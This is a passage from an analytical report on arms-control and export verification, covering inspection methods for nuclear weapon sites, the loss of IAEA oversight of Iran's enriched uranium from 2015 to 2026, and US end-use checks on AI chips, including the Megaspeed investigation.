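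For security reasons the team could not take the detailed gamma data off the site, so they rebuilt the test in a Princeton laboratory with cubes of depleted uranium. After adjusting for the different amounts and measuring times, they got counts within about 10% of the Menzingen result in the uranium range and 25% in the plutonium range. The instrument therefore worked roughly as expected, and the main problem was background radiation.

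As a result, the inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons at a site that had none. The formula for an empty search assumed no false alarms, but one of the two empty containers at Menzingen raised one. Two containers are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Suppose, though, that half of all sites without weapons set off an alarm and every site with weapons did. An alarm would then raise the estimated probability of weapons from 20% to only about 33%, and a host hiding weapons could blame stray radiation. If the host agrees, moving containers to a clean area before testing would avoid this error.

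Lepowsky and colleagues describe two ways to cheat that nobody tried at Menzingen. A host could hide a radioactive source near the detector during the background reading, which would raise the alarm level and let a real weapon pass. It could also store weapons partly disassembled, with the nuclear parts somewhere inspectors cannot go. American proposals in the 1980s included warheads with insertable nuclear components, so inspectors may have to examine quite small objects. The exercise showed that the procedures are workable, but it could not measure how often inspectors would catch a host trying to deceive them.

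### Satellites before the visit

A host with something to hide could clear the site between the first notice and the inspectors' arrival. This is a realistic concern, because Russia is known to have moved mobile missiles off their base after receiving notice of a New START inspection, although this did not violate the treaty.

Open Nuclear Network asked six commercial satellite companies to photograph Menzingen during this 44-hour period, and two were able to. They took two optical and two radar images, the first of which came 25 hours after the notice. Cloud prevented a clear optical image until the day after the inspection. Radar works through cloud, and one radar image, recorded over ten seconds, appeared to show a vehicle moving on an exit ramp near a building whose auxiliary status the inspectors later challenged.

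A host that began clearing the site as soon as it received notice would have had a full day before the first of these pictures was taken. Podvig and his co-authors answer that a host cannot know which commercial satellites the other side has hired, and that removing all the weapons from a store would take several vehicles, guards and security measures. A government would also have its own satellites. This argument is good for a full store but weaker for a host that has kept only one or two weapons.

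Satellites were more useful for checking buildings. One company's archive held 109 images of Menzingen going back to 2001. Before the inspectors arrived, analysts used older images to identify several structures missing from the diagram. A record that long would make it very hard for a host to hide major construction at a known site.

### Radio echoes as a seal on a room

A host that controls the building may tamper with the seals and cameras inspectors leave behind. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) tested an alternative that uses the room itself as the seal.

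A radio signal in a closed metal room bounces off the walls and contents before it reaches a receiving antenna. The received signal depends on where each object stands, so it acts as a fingerprint of the room. A single fingerprint would be useless as a seal, because the owner could record the signal and play it back after removing the contents. The researchers therefore added 20 small aluminium mirrors on motors, and each combination of mirror positions produces its own fingerprint.

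An inspector has to visit once, to install the equipment and seal the room. She records the fingerprints for many random mirror settings and keeps the list secret. Later, from her own country, she sends the owner one of these settings, and the owner has to turn the mirrors and return the measured signal within a short time. If it matches her record, the room is undisturbed. She uses each setting only once, and she can add other random settings so the owner doesn't know which answers she can check.

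The test room was a steel container six metres long, filled with empty steel drums. Each measurement covered 100 radio frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz and took about 0.4 seconds, including the time to turn the mirrors. The researchers put one drum on a sliding table and could detect a movement of about one millimetre. A movement of 7.5 millimetres changed the signal as much as removing the drum. Over four weeks, drift in the measurements from causes such as temperature and humidity stayed much smaller than the differences between mirror settings.

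The paper also considers how an owner might fake the answers. At least 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) mirror settings differ enough to matter, far too many to record in advance. A full simulation of the radio waves would involve about a trillion unknowns, roughly a thousand times more than the largest such simulations at the time, and the owner would have only seconds to run it. The most promising attack was to train a neural network to predict the signals, but a network trained on about a million recorded examples could not fool the verifier when 16 or more mirrors were in use.

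Extrapolating from these results, Tobisch and colleagues estimate that an owner could defeat the 20-mirror system with about 11 million examples, which would take eight weeks of continuous measurement, while a treaty would need protection for years. More mirrors would slow the attack, but the estimate depends on better neural networks not greatly reducing the number of examples needed.

The method shows that a room has not changed, whatever it contains. In a withdrawal, an inspector who had seen an empty vault could use the method to check that it stayed empty, or an owner could use it to show that weapons had stayed in storage at home. Routine maintenance would disturb the fingerprint and probably require another visit. The test container stood indoors at a research institute, where conditions are easier than at a military base.

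### A proof that the owner stages itself

Patton and Podvig propose demonstrative verification, a formal version of displays like the uncovering of Soviet missiles at sea in 1962. It is meant for a state that can't get a treaty or whose rivals won't send inspectors. Anyone could check the result with commercial satellite images.

The main example is a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It publishes the locations of all 300 silos and privately lists 200 that are empty. It adds a long random number to each entry on the private list, then runs the result through a hash function, which turns a text into a short code. Anyone who has the text can recompute the code, but nobody can practically work back from the code to the text or find a different text with the same code. The state then publishes the 200 codes, which commits it to the list without revealing which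 silos are empty.

Every six months a public source of random numbers picks two entries. The University of Chile runs one suitable source, which uses data from earthquake sensors and Santiago's public transport. The state reveals the text of both entries, and anyone can check that they match the published codes. Another random number picks one of the two silos, and the state opens it for observation the next day. Patton and Podvig shorten each code to eight characters in their worked example, but a real list would have to use the full code, since a computer can find a false entry that matches eight characters after a few billion attempts.

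If the state really has 150 missiles in place, only 150 silos are empty, and it has to fill 50 more lines on its list. If it lists loaded silos on those lines, each demonstration has a 25% chance of picking one. The chance of exposure reaches 68% after two years and 90% after four.

A state could make its cheating harder to detect by listing 50 of the empty silos twice, so that every silo drawn would be empty. The procedure draws two entries to guard against duplicates, but the chance of drawing both copies of the same silo is only about 0.25% each time, or 5% over ten years. Patton and Podvig acknowledge that this chance is small. It would grow with each draw if the state kept the same list, because observers could compare all the entries revealed so far, but the state may replace its list whenever it likes. Drawing about 24 entries at once would raise the chance of finding a duplicate to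 roughly one half, but would also reveal 24 empty silos.

The one-day notice period is also a weak point, and a shorter one would be safer. Patton and Podvig say that one day's notice guarantees that the state can't remove a missile from the chosen silo, but they estimate that taking off the warheads would take at least several hours and removing the missile several more. The state could therefore do both within a day, although satellites might be watching.

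Showing that the silo is empty is difficult. Commercial satellites can distinguish details of about 30 centimetres, but it is hard to tell from existing pictures of open silos whether a missile is inside. The state could light the interior, or observers could try radar. Leaving the cover open for a long time might be enough, because missiles and warheads need a controlled environment and a state is unlikely to expose them to the weather.

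Another option is an unbroken live video in which the camera crew travels from a recognisable place to the silo and paints a pattern on the ground beside it. A satellite could photograph the pattern a week later to confirm the location.

For weapons in a bunker, the state would keep heavy barriers in front of the door. Metal reflectors on the barriers would return a strong radar signal, which might let satellites detect movements of a few millimetres. Shipping containers could serve the same purpose, and soft ground might show truck tracks. Nobody would need to see inside the bunker, but this method shows only that the door has stayed blocked. To prove that a host's vault was empty, someone would first have to establish that it was empty when the barriers went up.

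Patton and Podvig outline a field experiment for each idea. One would use live video, satellite images and, if possible, a real empty silo. In the other, researchers would take a radar image of reflectors and everyday metal objects, move some of them and put them back, then check whether a second image showed that they had been moved.

### Who chooses what observers see

Patton and Podvig accept that rivals can dispute an ordinary display, because the state holding it chooses what to show. They cite Russia's January 2019 display of the 9M729 missile to military attachés, which did not settle the dispute over the US claim that the missile violated the INF Treaty.

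Patton and Podvig propose taking most of these choices away from the state. It must announce its commitment and procedure in advance, a random number it doesn't control selects the silo, and the pictures come from satellites that belong to others. This is a good solution for the silos on the list if the problem of duplicates can be solved. But the state still writes the list, and the procedure would not reveal a weapon kept somewhere else. Patton and Podvig do not claim that demonstrative verification can replace inspections under a treaty.

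The other methods also depend on access to known sites. The Menzingen inspectors needed access and a list of sites, and the radio system needs one visit to a known room. Podvig defends the reliance on known sites on the grounds that Russia and the United States keep their nuclear weapons carefully in special stores, with security fences that satellites can see. Russia also gave the United States information about its storage sites when it accepted American help to secure them. A state could move weapons elsewhere, but he expects it to do so only in an extreme crisis.

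This is convincing for established American and Russian bases in peacetime, where other governments have watched the stores for decades and can check the list themselves. It is less convincing for a recent or secret deployment. If Moscow had offered in 1962 to open a randomly chosen bunker in Cuba, the result would have depended on whether its list included the bunkers with the short-range warheads, which the Americans never found.

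## Iran, 2015 to 2026: a stockpile that inspectors lost sight of

Iran is both the owner and the host of its enriched uranium. In 2015 the IAEA had a reliable count of the uranium Iran had declared, and most of it left the country by ship within six months of an agreement. In 2026 the United States and Iran again agreed to deal with a stockpile, but by then inspectors had not seen the most dangerous part of it for a year. The second attempt tests how a removal plan works when the inspectors' count is out of date.

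### The shipment of December 2015

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. In July 2015 Iran promised six world powers that for 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, with none enriched above 3.67%.

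On 28 December 2015 a ship left for Russia with more than 11 tonnes of Iran's low-enriched uranium material, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said the cargo included all the uranium enriched to 20% that Iran had not already made into fuel plates for a research reactor. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the steps it had promised, and the main nuclear sanctions ended.

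The IAEA could confirm the new, lower total because it already had accounts for the old one. Its inspectors start from the operator's record of each cylinder. They weigh the cylinder, subtract its empty weight and take a sample, which a laboratory analyses. The amount of uranium-235 is then:

(full weight − empty weight) × share of uranium in the compound × enrichment

A cylinder with 30 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60% holds about 20 kilograms of uranium, including 12 kilograms of uranium-235. If someone had refilled it with material enriched to 5%, it would weigh the same, but a sample would show only about one kilogram of uranium-235.

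Seals and cameras keep inspectors' measurements valid between visits. When cylinders leave the country, the amount shipped plus the amount left behind must equal the total measured earlier.

These accounts covered only declared uranium. From 2019 the agency pressed Iran, without success, to explain uranium traces at places it had never declared. The removal itself worked, but Iran kept its centrifuges, and the agreement allowed it to run some of them. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. The capability it had kept was enough to rebuild the stockpile, which reached almost ten tonnes of enriched uranium by June 2025.

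### How the count went out of date

Inspectors' access had narrowed long before the bombing. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, including to undeclared places. Iran also closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi later warned the agency's board that Iran was not answering requests for access to monitoring equipment. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, he said the agency's confidence that it could maintain continuity of knowledge had "recently significantly further declined". Inspectors still measured uranium at the enrichment plants, so they could count the material well, but they no longer had a good count of the centrifuges.

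On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty that obliges it to declare nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The same day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

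The IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile is therefore for 13 June 2025. Its February 2026 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, gives these figures for the uranium held as uranium hexafluoride. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that each batch was at the top of its range.

| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
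| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 |

The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one nuclear explosive. At 60% enrichment that is about 42 kilograms of uranium, so 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The other eight were estimated from the plants' operating records, so the uncertainty was about a fifth of the amount needed for one weapon. Few verifiers in the earlier cases knew the starting quantity this precisely.

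On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency aims to detect the loss of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, and by the end of July it was telling Iran that its check of the stockpile was overdue. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections at all declared sites. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board demanded information about the stockpile.

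Until February 2026, Iran let inspectors into its undamaged facilities. They made at least one visit to each of those that held nuclear material, but did not get into any of the bombed facilities. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again. According to a second report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency stopped its inspections once more, and by early June it had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium.

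### Watching the tunnels at Isfahan

Much of the most highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The agency wrote to Iran about this on 6 February and asked for an inventory check in the tunnels.

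The traffic could have meant that Iran was taking uranium out, or that crews were clearing rubble, guarding the site or protecting the entrance against another attack. The agency did not choose between these explanations. It had also seen activity at the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and wrote that without access it could not confirm the purpose of the activity at any of the sites.

Enriched uranium is hard to track by satellite because there is so little of it. As uranium hexafluoride, the entire 60% stock weighs about 650 kilograms without its containers, so a few lorries could carry it. Particle News, a news aggregator, describes an unusually informative Airbus satellite image, taken before the fighting, of a lorry taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. The IAEA believes they held highly enriched uranium. But this account is second-hand, and even a perfect image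 would not show what the containers held or whether they stayed in the tunnel.

According to the same summary, Grossi thinks most of the highly enriched uranium is at Isfahan, with about 200 kilograms in the tunnels. These statements are not quite consistent, since 200 kilograms is less than half of the 440.9-kilogram total. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, gives the agency's estimate for one site as more than 200 kilograms. On either estimate, up to 240 kilograms could be elsewhere.

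Satellites were more useful for monitoring buildings. Iran reported an attack on its heavy-water plant on 27 March 2026, and two days later the agency could see severe damage. On 28 October Grossi told the UN Security Council that he had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that Iran was not rebuilding the known plants on a scale satellites could detect but, as with the bunkers in Cuba, it provides very little evidence about what was underground.

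### The memorandum of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 President Donald Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that was meant to end the war and gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal. In the text published by Iran Watch, *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the two countries agree to decide what happens to the enriched material through a mechanism still to be negotiated, with "the minimum methodology to be down blending on site" under IAEA supervision. Down-blending means diluting enriched uranium with uranium of lower enrichment. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) has almost identical wording. A leaked draft published by CNN, *Memorandum of understanding between the US and Iran* (2026), did not mention dilution and left what happens to the material entirely to the final agreement.

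The word "minimum" let each side claim what it wanted. TRT World reported that American officials called on-site dilution a "floor, not the ceiling". Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association writes in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) that Trump still appeared to want the diluted uranium shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it.

Diluting the 60% stock to 5% would take about 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium and produce about 6.1 tonnes of reactor-grade material. Iran could enrich this again if it had working centrifuges, but reaching weapons grade would take much longer than it would from 60%, and six tonnes are harder to hide than 441 kilograms. Dilution would therefore remove the immediate danger, but inspectors would have to monitor the product for as long as it stayed in Iran. Shipping it abroad would end that task for the material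 shipped and let a second country measure the cargo on arrival, as happened with Syria's chemicals.

The options can be combined. In *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* (2026), Davenport proposes excavating the highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision and diluting it in Iran. Iran could then send the diluted uranium to an international fuel bank in Kazakhstan, sell it, or store it above ground under continuous monitoring. This is a sensible compromise, but each version starts with inspectors measuring the uranium, and the memorandum did not require Iran to let them in.

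The deal mentioned the IAEA only as the future supervisor of dilution and in a clause on ending the board's resolutions. It set no date for resuming inspections and did not require Iran to declare what had survived. Iran also promised to maintain "the current status quo of its nuclear program", which nobody could check without knowing what the status quo was. Fortune (2026) reported criticism that the deal was "not worth much" without stricter monitoring. Grossi was more hopeful, welcoming the recognition of the agency's role and offering to work out concrete steps with both countries (UN Geneva, 2026).

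### Sixty days without nuclear negotiations

Under the memorandum, the nuclear negotiations were to start only after both sides had begun to carry out other parts of the agreement, including the ceasefire, the end of the American naval blockade, the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz to shipping and relief from oil sanctions.

American and Iranian teams met in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June and in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. They set up working groups, including one on nuclear issues and one on monitoring. On 24 June Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote that there was "no plan for access to the attacked facilities and nuclear materials". The same day Grossi told reporters that inspections "will indeed take place", but inspectors did not get access to those facilities or materials.

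By then the ceasefire was close to collapse. At the end of June the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated, and on 14 July it reimposed the blockade. Boxerman, in *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal*, reports that Washington also withdrew the waivers on oil sanctions, and that both governments regarded the deal as basically dead weeks before the deadline passed in mid-August. Trump ruled out a renewal. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said, "We have not entered into any negotiations" (MercoPress, *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened*, 2026).

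Baghaei's statement can be reconciled with the meetings in Switzerland and Doha, which were about carrying out the memorandum. Under its terms, negotiations on a final deal had to wait. JD Vance, the US Vice President, claimed good progress on nuclear issues in Switzerland, whereas Baghaei said the Americans had stated their position and nobody had discussed details. The dispute over shipping ended the process before anyone had settled how to count the uranium, let alone remove it.

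### The referral to the Security Council

On 10 June, a week before the signing, the IAEA's board told Iran to provide complete inventories and all the access inspectors needed to check them, in a resolution published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran provided neither. On 9 September the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Reuters and AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) confirmed the vote and quoted the text. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

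The referral was unlikely to get inspectors into the tunnels, because Russia and China can veto Security Council resolutions. The board's previous referral, in 2006, led to sanctions. The world powers suspended them under the 2015 agreement, and they returned in 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains. So the council had already used much of its leverage. Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

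Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report that the agency sent its members on 13 November. The plant is at Isfahan, and Iran declared it the day before the bombing. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where it was, what condition it was in or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in the same tunnel network as the stored uranium. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but no inspector had confirmed this.

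This plant makes the missing uranium more worrying. Uranium enriched to 60% is dangerous mainly because a small number of centrifuges could bring it to weapons grade fairly quickly. If the plant survived and has working machines, the stockpile and the means to finish enriching it may be in the same tunnels. There is no public evidence that the plant ever operated.

Two days after the report, Gharibabadi said on television that inspectors would get no access to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. On 18 November Grossi told reporters in Vienna that he could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

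### Iran's case and the agency's reply

Iran's simplest argument is that the American and Israeli strikes caused what the board called non-compliance. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes this argument to Baghaei. It is wrong about the original finding, which concerned the older, undeclared sites and which the board adopted the day before the first strike. It is largely right about the missing stockpile, since inspectors were measuring that uranium regularly until the strikes began.

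Iran has also said that access is unsafe or impossible. In a letter of 2 February 2026 it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and in September its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". According to a statement by the four Western governments in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Grossi has repeatedly said that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Nobody outside Iran has seen the tunnels, so Najafi may be right about some of them. But in February the agency offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant on paper, at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's offices in Tehran. Iran did not take up that offer, and damage at the sites cannot explain why.

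Fear of another attack can explain it, and this is Iran's best argument. Gharibabadi suspected that the inspections were meant to show how well American weapons had worked. In a November statement to IAEA members, Iran pointed out that the United States sits on the agency's board and would learn what inspectors found. It also mentioned an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and said there was no guarantee that the findings would not guide further strikes. This is an unusually severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. If inspectors reported that 200 kilograms of uranium had survived behind a particular tunnel door, a military planner could use the report to choose a target.

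The agency replied partly on legal grounds. Grossi wrote on 3 February that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats", because the safeguards agreement remained in force. The agency acknowledged in its February report that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, and it offered to negotiate procedures that took Iran's security into account. The Cairo agreement was supposed to do this. Grossi said in November that it had dealt with Iranian worries about safety and contamination, but that Iran had since begun to insist on a wider political settlement. He proposed a gradual technical return that would not depend on reaching that settlement first. Asked about the reward, he answered that the most credible information about the programme comes from inspectors.

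Grossi has the better legal argument, but Iran fears that a site will be bombed after his inspectors visit it, and only the United States and Israel could promise not to do that. Iran, Russia and China asked for credible guarantees against further attacks in a joint statement on 18 November, according to *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* in Israel National News. Iran also gains from the uncertainty, since a stockpile that nobody can locate is useful in negotiations and hard to destroy from the air.

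For these reasons, Iran's refusal is weak evidence that it has diverted uranium to a weapons programme. A government that only wanted to hide the location of its surviving stock would probably refuse too. But the refusal still prevents anyone from finding out whether Iran has diverted any.

### Rebuilding the baseline

If Iran let inspectors back in, they would first need a declaration from Iran to check. The agency has asked for a special report on all the enriched uranium and for updated design information on the damaged plants. Iran would have to state how much enriched uranium it still has, in what form and where.

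Someone would then have to dig out the material, and inspectors should be there from the start. If Iran excavated the containers without them, inspectors could not later tell whether a missing one had been under the rubble. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and releases hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, so crews would have to work slowly around damaged cylinders.

Intact seals could save inspectors much time. If a container from the tunnels still had its IAEA seal, with the right number and no sign of tampering, its contents would probably be what inspectors had recorded before the war. They could confirm this by weighing and sampling some of the containers. If a seal was broken, perhaps by the bombing, they would have to measure all of that container's contents again. Uranium that was inside the machinery at Natanz or Fordow when the bombs fell would have had no container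 seal. Sealed cameras like those the OPCW used near Aleppo might give inspectors a first look at tunnels too dangerous to enter.

The hardest part would be accounting for losses. Suppose Iran presented 395 kilograms of the 60% uranium and said the rest had leaked when bombs hit a store. The missing 46 kilograms would be slightly more than enough for one weapon. Leaked uranium hexafluoride leaves solid uranium compounds behind, so samples from the rubble could show that material of the right enrichment had escaped there. The amount would be much harder to establish, because the deposits would be uneven and fire, water or earlier clearance work could have moved them. If inspectors concluded that between 20 and 60 kilograms had leaked, Iran's account would be plausible, but its rivals could still suspect that it had kept enough for a bomb.

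A ship could carry the 395 kilograms to Russia under seal, as in 2015, and the agency could confirm the full amount, but that would not show what happened to the other 46 kilograms. By the formula for an empty search, a later search that found nothing would help very little, because the missing object could be the size of a gas cylinder and the country is large. Removing only the 60% stock would also leave behind the larger stock enriched to 5%, which contained up to 301 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 60% stock did.

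Finally, Iran's stockpile may now exceed the June 2025 figure of 440.9 kilograms. The agency has had no inventory of Iran's centrifuges since 2021 and has never seen the fourth enrichment plant. If Iran has enriched uranium anywhere since the bombing, inspectors could recover all 440.9 kilograms and still miss some. To rule this out, they would need access to the workshops, the production records and the people who ran the machines, the kind of evidence Syria withheld until its government fell.

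## AI chips abroad, 2022 to 2026: how export conditions are checked in host states

No state is publicly known to have withdrawn AI chips from another country under an agreed verification scheme. The closest practice is export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and its officials sometimes go abroad to check that chips sold elsewhere have stayed with the buyer. Here the United States is the verifier, the company that bought the chips is the owner, and the country where they are located is the host. These checks are meant to confirm that the chips are still in place rather than that they have left, but both kinds of check require a baseline and someone's permission to inspect.

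### End-use checks

An end-use check is a visit by an exporting state's officials to confirm that the location and use of exported goods match the licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these checks for the United States. BIS can visit a buyer before granting a licence or after the goods arrive. Specialists use trade records and intelligence reports to choose a shipment, and BIS notifies the foreign government or the company. An export control officer then arranges the visit with the American embassy and the host government.

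The officer rates the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or because nobody could find out where the goods had gone.

BIS has few of these officers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers October 2021 to September 2023, when BIS had 11 officers and one analyst in ten places around the world. Two agents also travelled abroad from the United States. BIS recorded 2,988 checks on goods of all kinds in those two years. If the 11 officers had made all of them, each would have averaged about 136 a year.

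The auditors calculate that the checks reached less than 1% of exported items. BIS replied that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or harmless, which is fair. But its specialists were searching millions of shipping records by hand without a common method, so BIS could not say what share of the risky exports it had checked.

The audit focused on 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus. Officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS combines the unfavourable and unverified checks, nearly 20% of the total, and presents them as evidence that the checks work. In most of those cases, though, the officer had failed to get an answer rather than found a violation.

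A verifier's response to unanswered questions therefore matters, and BIS did little. Only 8 of the 94 unverified checks led to an entry on its public Unverified List. One company had ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it.

### Making refusal expensive

A host government can obstruct a check without refusing it. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, said that China's Ministry of Commerce routinely constrained American checks and sometimes allowed only half a day to complete them (Export Compliance Daily, 2022).

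In October 2022, along with new US chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) amended its rules so that a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" with checks could put a company on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled American goods to a listed company, and BIS usually refuses it. A companion memorandum set the timetable, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. If the host government had still not allowed a check 60 days after the request, BIS would generally begin adding the company to the Unverified List, according to another law firm's note, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. That listing suspends exemptions from licensing. After another 60 days, BIS could begin the process for the Entity List.

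Under the rule a company "may" go on the Entity List, but a committee of several government departments decides by majority vote whether to add it.

Under this policy, companies that may have done nothing wrong face the consequences when their government refuses inspections. BIS acknowledged this in the rule, which it extended to companies "at significant risk" of acting against American interests because of what their governments do. The companies then have a reason to press their government to let the inspectors in.

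BIS put 31 Chinese companies and institutes on the Unverified List when it issued the rule. Within weeks, in December 2022, it took 26 Chinese entities off the list after completing checks on them, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because it still could not verify them, Export Compliance Daily reported. Russia was already under severe export restrictions and had little trade left to lose, while China still bought a great deal from American suppliers. The policy seems to have worked where the host wanted to go on trading. The Chinese checks may not have been thorough, however, since a half-day visit can count as a completed check.

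Refusing a check is also better evidence of guilt when it would cut the host's companies off from American supplies, because an innocent host then has more reason to agree. The threat of losing supplies is weaker against a company that has already diverted its chips and wants no more. It would also be weaker in a withdrawal, because a host that is losing its AI chips anyway has fewer future deliveries to protect, unless it wants other American goods.

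### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Many companies believed this was legal, because Chinese firms could not buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad. American investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips also went to China. There has been no public finding that the company broke the rules, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

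The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to an official statement reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia, the American designer of the chips, for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

On 24 June 2025 American agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore. The American statement calls the visit an on-site end-use check conducted with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore's home affairs ministry, quoted in CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026), calls it a "voluntary" check by the US Bureau of Industry and Security and says Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, was present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day for their own investigation and impounded her passport.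 Both descriptions of the visit may be accurate, but they imply different powers. A voluntary check needs the company's consent, while the police could rely on Singapore's law.

Neither government has published what the check found. The agents could have read contracts and invoices at Megaspeed and questioned Huang about them, but not counted the servers in Malaysia. The ministry said the companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without the servers entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else.

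Investigators would need an account of Megaspeed's chips like the one the IAEA keeps for uranium. The number delivered to Megaspeed should equal the number in its data centres, in storage and lawfully passed on. Trade records gave a fair idea of how many were delivered. American officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

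Nvidia's own staff inspected Megaspeed's data centres and saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips there, according to a second-hand account in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the warehouse stock accounted for the rest of the chips. Without a count of that stock, nobody outside Nvidia can check the company's assurance that the chips "are where they are supposed to be". As the seller, Nvidia also had an interest in what its inspection found.

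Even a complete count would be accurate only for the day it was made. Tom's Hardware reports that in other smuggling cases, companies took the chips out of their servers after an inspection. An inspector therefore has to record the serial numbers of both the chips and the servers, and inspect them again later.

In early 2026, Indonesian police inspected premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The newspaper relied on one anonymous Indonesian official, who also said investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet.

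Part of this account has independent support. *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (NDTV, 2026) cites shipping records, reviewed by Reuters, that show the subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware, including H100 chips, between 2024 and 2026. So chips had arrived in Indonesia, and the police did not find them where they looked. But Megaspeed used an office in Jakarta and rented space in an industrial estate 45 kilometres away, and it is unclear from The Straits Times whether police searched both. The empty racks are good evidence about one site but poor evidence that the chips were moved to China, for which the anonymous official is the only public source.

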